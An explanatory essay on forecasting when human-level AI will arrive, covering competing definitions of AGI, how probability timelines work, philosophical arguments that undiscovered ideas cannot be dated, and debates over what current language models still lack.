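# Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive, and why confident dates are hard to justify

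## What a forecast of human-level AI says

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that does virtually all cognitive work at least as well as people do. The companies trying to build it mostly use the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean roughly the same thing. Some executives think it has already arrived, some forecasters expect it within a year or two, and other researchers think it is decades away or decline to give a date. Governments, companies and individual researchers plan around these dates, so it matters what they are based on.

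A forecast of human-level AI consists of an event and a probability distribution over the dates when it might happen. Forecasters call this distribution a timeline. It gives a probability for each year, and for the event never happening. Much of the apparent disagreement about dates comes from disagreement about what counts as human-level AI.

### The event

One very demanding definition of human-level AI comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which, read literally, includes physical work such as plumbing. Respondents could ignore tasks that benefit from being done by a human, such as sitting on a jury, and were told to consider whether such machines would be feasible, not whether people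 would adopt them. Other respondents were asked when machines could take over every occupation, under the same conditions. The pooled answers gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two dates ought to be close.

Other definitions cover only work that can be done on a computer. One that forecasters often use is AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. This requires no robots, and the word "current" fixes the list of jobs, so new kinds of work don't change what the AI must be able to do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that beats humans at "most economically valuable work",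 as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. This definition is looser because "most" is open to interpretation.

Transformative AI is a different sort of event because it is defined by its effects on the world rather than by a list of abilities. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, uses the term for AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is at least doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. A system could pass every expert-level test and still not meet this definition for a while, for instance because there are too few chips to run many copies of it.

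A forecast's date depends on which event is being forecast. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg gives minimal AGI even odds by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years later. From the same evidence, he could therefore answer "2028" or "the early 2030s", depending on which kind of AGI is meant. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has accepted a lower bar. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes an interview in which Huang said AGI had been achieved, taking it to mean an AI agent creating a briefly viral app worth a billion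 dollars, though he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Forecast dates also depend on conditions, which are easy to leave out when repeating a forecast. Grace and colleagues told the respondents who got the question about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Lifland and colleagues forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and no government slows it. Suppose a forecaster thinks a slowdown is 40% likely, and gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and 10% with one. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%, but a headline that omits the condition would give it as 50%. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord counts this change from "could" to "will" among the common errors.

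### A cloud seen from below

None of these definitions has a sharp boundary, but Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (2026) explains why this matters less than one might fear, at least from a distance. It compares human-level AI to a cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. From the valley, hikers can use the ideas of being "inside the cloud" and "above the cloud" to plan their climb. They can plan to rope themselves together where visibility will be poor, and pack cameras for the view from the top. After some hours of climbing, they notice a faint haze. Visibility shrinks metre by metre, and later grows again. They were certainly inside the cloud at some point, but nobody can name the step on which they entered.

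In late 2026, people in the field still disagree about what counts as AGI. Huang said in September that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Legg called such announcements premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found researchers who would require much less or much more of a system before calling it AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google believes AGI came with the first large language models, because mastering language let them do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, who helped popularize the term AGI, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models use.

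One reader of Ord's essay objected that its signs of transformative AI are too vague to settle who was right about timelines. Ord had offered several: AI is able to take over from humanity, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. These could happen years apart, and people could argue for years about whether any one of them had happened, as they now do about AGI.

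Ord answered that no crisp definition serves the same purpose, because the reason for making the forecast is to know by when preparations must be finished. A forecast about 99% of remote jobs would still require a second forecast, of the time between that event and the one that matters. It would also lead to disputes about the last 1%, which may include jobs that people keep for reasons of legal responsibility or personal trust, and which has no bearing on danger.

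That seems right for planning, but it doesn't help much in deciding whom to believe, because no outcome could prove the forecaster wrong. The practical remedy is to forecast narrower milestones alongside the vague one, as the AI Futures Project does. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Even this milestone will be hard to check, because no company will ever face that choice and outsiders will have to guess what it would have chosen.

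### The dates

A hypothetical forecaster has chosen an event to forecast and, at the end of 2026, divides 100 percentage points of probability among the years in which it might happen.

| Period | Chance that the event happens in it | Chance that it has happened by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 14% | 24% |
| 2029 | 11% | 35% |
| 2030 | 8% | 43% |
| 2031 | 7% | 50% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 70% |
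| 2037–2046 | 12% | 82% |
| 2047–2066 | 8% | 90% |
| Later, or never | 10% | – |

The mode is the most likely single year, here 2028. The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%, here the end of 2031. The 80% interval runs from the date with a 10% chance to the date with a 90% chance, here from the end of 2027 to the end of 2066. Forecasters seldom give an average date, because the average is undefined if "never" has any probability.

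The probability is concentrated in the early years and spread thinly over the later ones, because the event cannot happen in the past but could be delayed indefinitely. Real timelines have this shape. In August 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His median is about two and a half years after his 10% date, and his 90% date is more than forty years after the median.

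Suppose a journalist asks the invented forecaster for a single year. If the forecaster gives the mode, 2028, the chance that human-level AI will have arrived by then is only 24%. If the forecaster gives the median, 2031, most listeners will take it to mean 2031 give or take a year. According to the table, the chance of arrival in that three-year window is about 19%, assuming the 20 points for 2032–2036 are spread evenly. Neither year conveys the one-in-ten chance that human-level AI arrives within a year or the one-in-ten chance that it takes more than forty years, and a sensible plan has to allow for both.

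The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. At the time, the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Ord complains that many media outlets still reported 2027 as a precise prediction, and he expects people to dismiss the whole group if that year passes uneventfully.

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a hundred different events a 10% chance each and about ten of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, and human-level AI will arrive at most once. If it arrives in 2028, that won't refute someone who gave a 24% chance of its arriving by then, or prove right someone who gave 90%. Evidence of calibration has to come from other questions that are settled sooner, and that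 skill may not carry over to forecasting human-level AI. Calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

### Two claims about the date

By the autumn of 2026, AI could do enough to satisfy many older definitions of AGI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an agent can work out the goal in unfamiliar environments, AGI Society reports that Astra scores 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when its reasoning is preserved between requests. OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question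 about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a stronger, unreleased model generated the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. AI has also begun to speed up AI research itself. But Astra scores only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Ben Goertzel, another early champion of AGI, told Musser that Astra only does faster what Goertzel could do unaided, and that it lacks a creative spark.

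How much is still missing, and how long will it take? Two short answers compete.

One argument is that nobody can date human-level AI, because it needs discoveries that nobody has made yet and nobody can know when someone will make them. The other is that AI abilities follow a measured curve, so human-level AI will arrive when the curve reaches the required level. Hastings-Woodhouse gave a simple example of the second argument in October 2025. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had found that the length of task an AI can complete was doubling every seven months. If that trend continues, AIs will carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade, or by 2027 at the faster rate of 2024–25, when the length doubled every four months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extended several newer curves to the point where a company would rather rely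 on AIs alone to do its research than on the best human researchers without AI. Most of the dates fell between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Such dates depend on the curve keeping its shape and on knowing which point on it corresponds to the event being forecast.

The claim about unknown discoveries is harder to pin down, because people use the same words for three different things.

Some people who say the arrival of human-level AI can't be predicted mean only that no one can give a precise date. The Japanese technology editor Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, argues that people recognise real turning points only in hindsight, so no simulation can predict the month and year. Few forecasters would disagree. Ord thinks "we don't know" is the best short summary of the subject, but he still gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from about three years away to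 more than a hundred.

Others mean that there is no useful probability, and that any percentage attached to 2030 or 2050 is baseless. This is a much stronger position. Someone who holds it can't justify saying that human-level AI will come within three years, or that it won't.

And some mean that the date is distant. That is itself a forecast, with most of its probability on late years, and it needs its own evidence, such as a reason to think that many discoveries are still missing or that discoveries of this kind usually take decades. Not knowing when a discovery will come isn't such a reason, because an unforeseeable discovery could also come next month.

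To tell which of these a speaker means, you can ask them for the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030. Someone who means "no precise date" will give a number, perhaps a large one, while someone who means "a distant date" will give a small one. Someone who means "no useful probability" has to decline to give a number. They also have to decline to agree with anyone who says "not in our lifetimes", because that claim implies a low probability.

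## The argument that an undiscovered idea cannot be dated

People who decline to put a date on human-level AI often rely on an argument about discoveries in general, which philosophers worked out long before anyone was making plans around AI. Applied to AI, it goes roughly like this:

1. Human-level AI needs at least one idea that nobody has had yet.
2. Nobody can know the content of that idea before someone has it.
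3. So nobody can know when someone will have it, or even give useful odds.
4. So human-level AI is a long way off.

Hardly anyone writes out all four lines, but it's easy to go from the first to the last without noticing the steps between them. The philosophers argued only for line 2, and they were right about it. The argument goes wrong when people move from a claim about an idea's content to a claim about its date.

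### What Popper and MacIntyre showed

The philosopher of science Karl Popper attacked what he called historicism, the belief that scholars can foretell the course of history. In his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he admitted that his earlier arguments had only shown historicism to be a poor method, and announced that he had since refuted it. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines the proof: the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

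The argument depends mostly on its middle premise, which holds because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. The conclusion applies only to events that new knowledge could affect. Astronomers can still predict eclipses, because nothing people are likely to learn soon will change the Moon's orbit. Weaker claims about society may also be exempt. Mises Wire mentions the defence that Marx described tendencies rather than an inevitable future, in which case Popper's refutation would not apply to him. An AI timeline is partly protected in the same way, because it spreads probability over many years and doesn't commit the forecaster to any one course of events.

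Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story about someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and by doing so invents the wheel, so there is nothing left to predict. MacIntyre concluded that the notion of predicting a radically new concept is "conceptually incoherent". Ballor quotes the passage in *Tempering predictions of progress*.

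The argument covers only radically new concepts. Ballor was commenting on a speech in which Bill Gates predicted advances in speech recognition, touch screens and tablets that read handwriting. Gates could describe these in advance because they mostly combined concepts that people already had. Line 1 assumes that human-level AI is more like the wheel than like a touch screen. That assumption needs evidence about AI, which neither Popper nor MacIntyre provides.

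The Stone Age forecaster can't describe the wheel, but can coherently predict that within ten years someone will find a much easier way to move heavy loads. That prediction describes what the invention will do but not how it will work. Definitions of human-level AI also leave out how it will work. A forecaster can fully specify the event, such as "AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs", without having the missing idea. The forecast may still be worthless, but MacIntyre's argument doesn't make it impossible.

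### From the content of an idea to its date

People often forecast the arrival of unknown things. A patent office can estimate how many patents it will grant next year and hire examiners to match, although each invention must by law be new. Ballor accepts that radical innovations are statistically likely to happen, even though nobody can know what they will be.

Records work in a similar way. Suppose a town has measured its rainfall for 50 years and its climate isn't changing. Counting next year, each of the 51 years is equally likely to be the wettest, so the chance of a record next year is 1 in 51, or about 2%. We can calculate this without knowing how much rain will fall or which storm will bring it. Similarly, if an insurer covers 100,000 houses and about one in a thousand burns down each year, it can plan for about 100 fires without knowing which houses will burn. In roughly 19 years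 out of 20, the number will fall between 80 and 120.

Each of these forecasts depends on knowing something about the process. Inventors file applications at a fairly steady rate, the climate stays the same, and many owners of similar houses have had fires. Human-level AI is more like a single house of a design that nobody has built before. The argument needs a further premise to get from "nobody can know the idea" to "nobody can give useful odds on its date", namely that people know too little about how such ideas arise to justify any probability.

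David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and follower of Popper, supplies a premise of this kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he denies that a good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect that outcome (quoted in Zender, *The Unknowable Future*). Deutsch told Walker, in an interview in *Against Bayesianism*, that people can legitimately use frequencies to predict probabilities if they have a good explanation of the physical process behind them, as they do for a shuffled pack of cards. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, but in Deutsch's view they cannot do this for objects from elsewhere in the galaxy. He considers it prophecy to announce that people will solve some problem within a given number of years.

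This argument depends on what a probability is, and Deutsch and the Bayesians disagree about that. Deutsch thinks it is a property of physical things, such as a pack of cards, which would mean that most of the probabilities in an AI timeline have no basis. Bayesians think it measures how strongly someone should believe a claim given what they know, and that people can express it as the odds at which they would bet. On their view, a forecaster can always give a probability, though it may rest on very little.

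Deutsch has a point that a percentage can make a guess look like a measurement, but a complete ban on dating anything that depends on new knowledge is hard to keep to. In the same interview, he praised a book that had argued the Soviet Union would collapse in about 1984, and judged the prediction correct and only five years out. What Soviet citizens and leaders learned in those years surely affected the collapse. Deutsch defended the book on the grounds that it explained why the system could not survive. If a good enough explanation can date such an event to within several years, AI forecasts deserve to be judged on the quality of their explanations rather than ruled out beforehand by a general principle about unknown ideas.

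A more modest version of the argument still holds. The patent office relies on a steady flow of inventions, but the rate at which AI researchers find ideas depends partly on things nobody has yet discovered or decided. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, listed several in 2013. Neuroscientists might work out how the brain achieves its intelligence, computing power might stop getting cheaper, a shock like the launch of Sputnik might start a race, or people might decide they don't want machines more powerful than themselves. Some of these would bring the date closer and others would push it back, which is a good reason to spread a forecast over many years, including early ones.

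### Easy calls and hard calls

Some predictions about technology don't need a date. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI distinguish easy calls about the future from hard ones. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, they say one sort of easy call is to notice that the laws of physics seem to allow something and predict that someone will eventually do it. Predicting exactly when it will happen is a hard call. A page on the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have added that the first would be ready in six years.

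In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk picks out two of the book's illustrations. If you buy a lottery ticket, nobody knows which numbers you will choose or which will come up, but you will almost certainly lose. If you drop an ice cube into hot water, nobody can work out where each molecule will go, but the ice will melt. In both cases, almost all the possible paths lead to the same outcome.

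It is less clear that almost all paths lead to human-level AI. It seems likely to be possible, and people who disagree about nearly everything else accept that it is. Deutsch wrote in a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website that the field of AGI had made no progress in six decades, but that AGI must be possible because of a deep property of the laws of physics. But people don't build everything that physics allows. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves hope that humanity will choose not to build superintelligence, so even their easy call holds only if people don't make that choice.

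The difference between easy and hard calls is also one of degree. Predicting that the ice will have melted in an hour is easier than predicting the second in which the last of it will disappear. Similarly, "human-level AI by 2200" is an easier call than "human-level AI in March 2029". Most of the timelines that people argue about, such as "40% by 2030" or "10% by 2028", lie somewhere between. The difficulty of calling the exact date doesn't make them baseless. The lottery example even supports giving odds, since the buyer knows them precisely while knowing nothing about the winning numbers. But those odds come from the rules of the lottery, and nobody has comparable rules for calculating the odds in AI research.

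### Why experts should be bad at dating AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses earlier psychological research on expert performance to assess whether experienced researchers can judge when human-level AI will arrive, even if the date can't be calculated. Experts do well on repetitive tasks where the problem is fairly predictable, can be split into parts and allows some objective analysis. They do badly on unique tasks where they have only their own judgement to rely on. Quick feedback matters most, and someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades for it.

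Predicting when AI will arrive is hard for forecasters on almost every count. The only clear advantage Armstrong and Sotala found is that people expect such forecasts to contain errors. They also found no sign in their database of past predictions that experts did better than anyone else.

These are reasons to distrust a researcher's gut feeling about the date, whether it is a confident "five years" or a confident "fifty", but not to distrust every method. Armstrong and Sotala point out that simple models often predict better than the experts whose criteria they use, and that experts can improve their chances by splitting the problem up and making interim predictions they can check. Forecasters have since done some of this. The AI Futures Project, for instance, forecasts the automation of coding separately from what follows it. This gives its forecasters feedback on the earlier steps, but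 not on the last step, from AI that does the work of software engineers to AI that does virtually all cognitive work.

How well anyone can predict the arrival of human-level AI also depends on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes lots of hard work and money, from "insight", which takes new and unexpected ideas. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video games take plenty of creative work, and they often come out late, but seldom absurdly late. Moore's law, the exponential improvement in computer chips, may be the best example, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a smooth curve. Insight is far harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They could say little about how long a proof would take, beyond that the conjecture's age suggests one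 is not imminent.

Even a great mathematician can badly misjudge when a problem will be solved. MIRI recounts that in the early 1920s David Hilbert told an audience that probably all of them would live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that a certain number built from the square root of two is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The proof about that number came a few years later and the proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis was still unsettled when MIRI told the story in 2013. Hilbert got the order backwards even though he could state each problem precisely. Armstrong and Sotala observe that for human-level AI, nobody can even state what the missing insights are.

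Armstrong and Sotala note that the arrival of human-level AI would be easier to date if any one of several insights were enough to produce it, because the date would depend only on when researchers found the first one. But a forecaster would need good grounds for believing that such alternatives exist. Someone who forecasts from grind alone likewise has to show that no new insight is required, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped that step.

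### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that there will be no clear signs that human-level AI is close, in which case forecasters could not wait for such signs instead of predicting dates. Its title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three didn't react, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but that people can leave without looking foolish when it rings, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

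Yudkowsky spends much of the essay arguing that researchers who say AGI is decades away don't know that it is. They often mean that they can't see how to build it. His central claim is that not seeing how to build something feels the same fifty years before its invention as it does two years before, and he cites Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, who both misjudged technologies they were about to create themselves. The people with the most knowledge and the best ideas determine when the invention comes, so those with average knowledge will be surprised. Tools also improve, which researchers overlook when they judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels this year. In 2017 Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks about five years before.

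If researchers say "fifty years" just as often when an invention is near as when it is far, the statement is uninformative about the date. Yudkowsky's examples don't show that they do. Wright's and Fermi's predictions are famous partly because they were so wrong, and we can't tell from a few memorable mistakes how often people said "fifty years" and were right. The examples do show that an inventor's sense of difficulty can be completely wrong even shortly before the invention works, but they don't show that measurements of progress fail in the same way.

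Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel at which well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense can resolve. The best systems at the time scored 50–60% on the schemas, and within months a paper reported about 70%. Yudkowsky argues that people who can't say what AI will be unable to do in two years should not be confident about what it will be unable to do in ten.

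The test is a little unfair to the panel, because naming the *least* impressive impossible feat requires knowing the exact limit of what AI will be able to do, which is the hardest part to know. Someone can be unsure where that limit will be in two years and still be fairly sure that AI won't manage feats well beyond it. The test does expose people who have no model of progress at all, but a panel that was sure AGI was two years away would find it just as awkward to name the most impressive thing AI will certainly do by next summer.

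The essay's forecast about public opinion has had mixed results. Yudkowsky predicted that there would never be a time before the end when people could call AGI imminent without fear of looking stupid. By late 2026, senior people at Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI were openly calling AGI near or already here. Yudkowsky allowed that people might start to talk more freely "very soon before the end", so this openness counts against the essay only if the end is not near, which is still disputed. He also expected the evidence to remain arguable and people to keep disagreeing about it, and they have.

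### Why "cannot be dated" does not mean "far off"

According to the essay, nobody will know after the next breakthrough how many more are needed. A commenter on the essay used a 20-sided die to explain why the wait could still be short. If you roll until you get a 1, the average remaining wait is always 20 rolls, however long you have been rolling. So even immediately before the 1 comes up, you will expect to need 20 more rolls, and your reasoning will be sound.

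The chance of getting the first 1 within five rolls is about 23%. The first 1 is most likely to come on the very next roll, at 5%, and less likely to come on any later roll, because a 1 may have come up already. So the discovery could come soon even if we can't see it coming.

Nobody knows the odds for AI, which is like rolling a die without knowing how many sides it has. Suppose it is equally likely to have 6 sides or 1,000. The average wait for a 1 is then 503 rolls, but there is still about a one-in-three chance of a 1 within the first six rolls, because the die may have only 6 sides. Similarly, someone who is unsure how hard a problem is has to allow some probability that it is easy.

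MIRI's 2013 article gives an example of a forecast based mostly on ignorance. Its author thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. This implies a more than 30% chance that AI arrives after 2043 and a more than 30% chance that it arrives before 2113. Evidence since then may justify one of those confident forecasts, but ignorance alone could never have justified 70% confidence that AI was more than 100 years away. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise warn on their book's website against treating an unknown date as a distant one.

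Human-level AI would be far off if many ideas were missing, or if the missing ideas were unusually hard to find. With the 20-sided die, the chance of rolling at least one 1 in the first 40 rolls is about 87%. The chance of rolling at least five 1s is only about 5%, even though each roll is just as unpredictable. Someone who expects human-level AI to take many decades therefore has to argue, from what AI can and can't yet do, that the number of missing ideas is closer to five than to one.

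## What present achievements show about what is still missing

In the 1960s, programs that played draughts and proved simple theorems convinced some researchers that they had taken the first steps towards human-level AI. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this reasoning the first-step fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, adopted the phrase. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus compared such researchers to someone who climbs a hill and expects to reach the sky by carrying on. His brother Stuart compared them to a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be making progress towards the Moon. The monkey is a few metres closer, but reaching the Moon takes a rocket, which the monkey can't develop by getting better at climbing.

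We can't tell how much progress an early success represents unless we know how far there is to go, but it can still be a real first step. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted twelve seconds, and less than sixteen years later two pilots crossed the Atlantic in a machine that worked on much the same principles. Dreyfus's point doesn't settle whether today's AI is more like the monkey or the aeroplane. Anyone who thinks it is like the monkey should be able to say what is missing and what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

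### Several ideas short

Two AI safety researchers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, tried to find the root of their disagreement in a written dialogue, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski initially gave a 50–60% chance that AI able to beat people at almost everything would arrive by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave a less than 4% chance that the AI companies' current line of work would produce it by then.

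Benson-Tilsen thinks that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, and that a computer won't acquire them by accident. Evolution found them by testing whole organisms over whole lifetimes. He thinks people have found only a few, and that the performance of language models is weak evidence that people have found the rest. In his view, the models lack "originariness", the ability to arrive at an idea yourself, whether or not someone else had it first. A small child mostly works out alone what a chair is and then attaches the word to it, whereas a language model takes the concept from the writing of people who already had it.

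*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that people drew only half the lesson from the success of language models. When the models turned out to write fluently about almost anything, people rightly concluded that someone had built something surprisingly general. They should also have concluded that fluent writing takes less general intelligence than they had supposed, which the essay calls the "missing update". We can infer that a person who talks sensibly about a branch of mathematics would recognise its structures in a new setting, but we can't infer this about a model that learned from a huge amount of such talk.

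The same essay warns against thinking "we just need X", where X might be memory or self-play. Researchers can build a version of X that fits the name but lacks X's full power. For example, a program that plays chess against a copy of itself uses self-play, but children learn from much richer play.

Demski's main reply was that companies keep changing how they train models, and each change has raised the limit on what a model can learn. A model that only imitates human text can at best do tasks that people have written many examples of. In 2022 OpenAI added training on human ratings, which raised the limit to whatever people can recognise as good. In 2024 it added training on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many long attempts, a program marks them, and the company trains the model on the ones that succeeded. The limit is then whatever a machine can check, which may be far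 above human level.

Demski also pointed out that researchers who fail to improve an AI can try again, so they don't have to foresee every obstacle. He added that an AI with no originality might still help people find the next idea, for instance by cutting thirty years of programming by graduate students to a few weeks. He suspected Benson-Tilsen of a "god of the gaps" argument, in which "creativity" means whatever AI can't do yet. He cited an experiment in which a model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen answered that the model had only attached a new label to something it already had, and that this was the easy part.

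Demski compared AI progress to water rising exponentially behind a dam. Benson-Tilsen replied that the recent rise came from models absorbing the store of human writing, which could not drive a second rise because they had already absorbed it. Demski thought this progress might still lead to another breakthrough, because AI could help researchers combine every good idea already published.

By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%. He counted about one major change in training every two years, so he expected people to produce only one or two more before AI was substantially speeding up the research. Either those changes or larger models alone would have to be enough before the money for scaling ran short in about 2028.

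Benson-Tilsen's figure of below 4% is hard to reconcile with his own uncertainty. He writes in the earlier essay that he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI needs, which would justify a wide spread of dates, including early ones. To get below 4%, he also has to claim that even a lucky researcher has about one idea of the right kind in a lifetime, and that the AI companies aren't working on such ideas. He bases the first claim on the history of ideas in general. Demski asked why the history of AI, where many smaller improvements have added up, shouldn't be the evidence instead.

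Benson-Tilsen named three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years: come up on their own with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as human-created ones, do insightful science on their own, and match the models of the time after training on a three-hundredth of the data.

### A different learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks language models lack a fairly simple core of intelligence that the human cortex has, and he expects it to be a single learning algorithm. The cortex has much the same structure throughout, and in his view it starts out knowing almost nothing. Yet the same brain design has taken people from the savannah to farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how it works. Byrnes believes that no amount of extra training will give language models the same ability, but that someone will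 eventually discover the algorithm that produces it.

In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes describes an experiment to test whether a trained model can learn a new field. A company would train a new model on data with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and everything that builds on it removed. It would then give the finished model some linear algebra textbooks and unlimited room for notes, and ask it hard questions that the textbooks don't answer. A human student could make progress after weeks or months of study. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

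His reason is that a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed after training. The model produces each new piece of text by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many new ideas it can build on top of one another. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. The student's brain changes as she studies, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week is clear in the fifth. The model can write notes, but it has to process them as if for the first time, so Byrnes regards them as equivalent to more pages of the textbook.

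One participant replied that a model could learn to write notes suited to itself, so that its first layers interpret "matrix" immediately and later layers build on it. He also doubted that automating AI research would require a stack of new concepts as deep as linear algebra, since models have already learned the relevant fields. Nobody has run the experiment, which would require training a large model from scratch on censored data, but it is still the most clearly defined test that anyone on this side of the argument has offered.

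### Scale, and learning on the job

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued similarly in Fortune (2025) that investors had staked about half a trillion dollars on the premise that more data and chips would be enough.

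Both claims are about scale alone, and the leading companies no longer rely on scale alone, so the claims are now hard to refute. Training on problems with checkable answers was already a new idea rather than more scale. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose early work showed how much scale could achieve, thinks the field has returned to an "age of research". If human-level AI comes from a language model with several more such ideas added, LeCun and Marcus could say they had been right, and so could people who bet on language models.

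LeCun has also named more specific gaps. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) covers his November 2026 reply to Elon Musk, who had announced the arrival of superintelligence. LeCun wrote that no car could yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. A machine that learned such things as quickly as people do would be evidence against his view. Other users replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving taxis already carry passengers. The first reply is fair, but LeCun pointed out that carmakers have billions of hours of driving data.

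The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI still lacks the ability to learn on the job, usually called continual learning. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thinks the researcher overlooked why employers value people. They pick up such tasks from a few remarks and some experience, so nobody has to build a new training programme for each small task in each laboratory.

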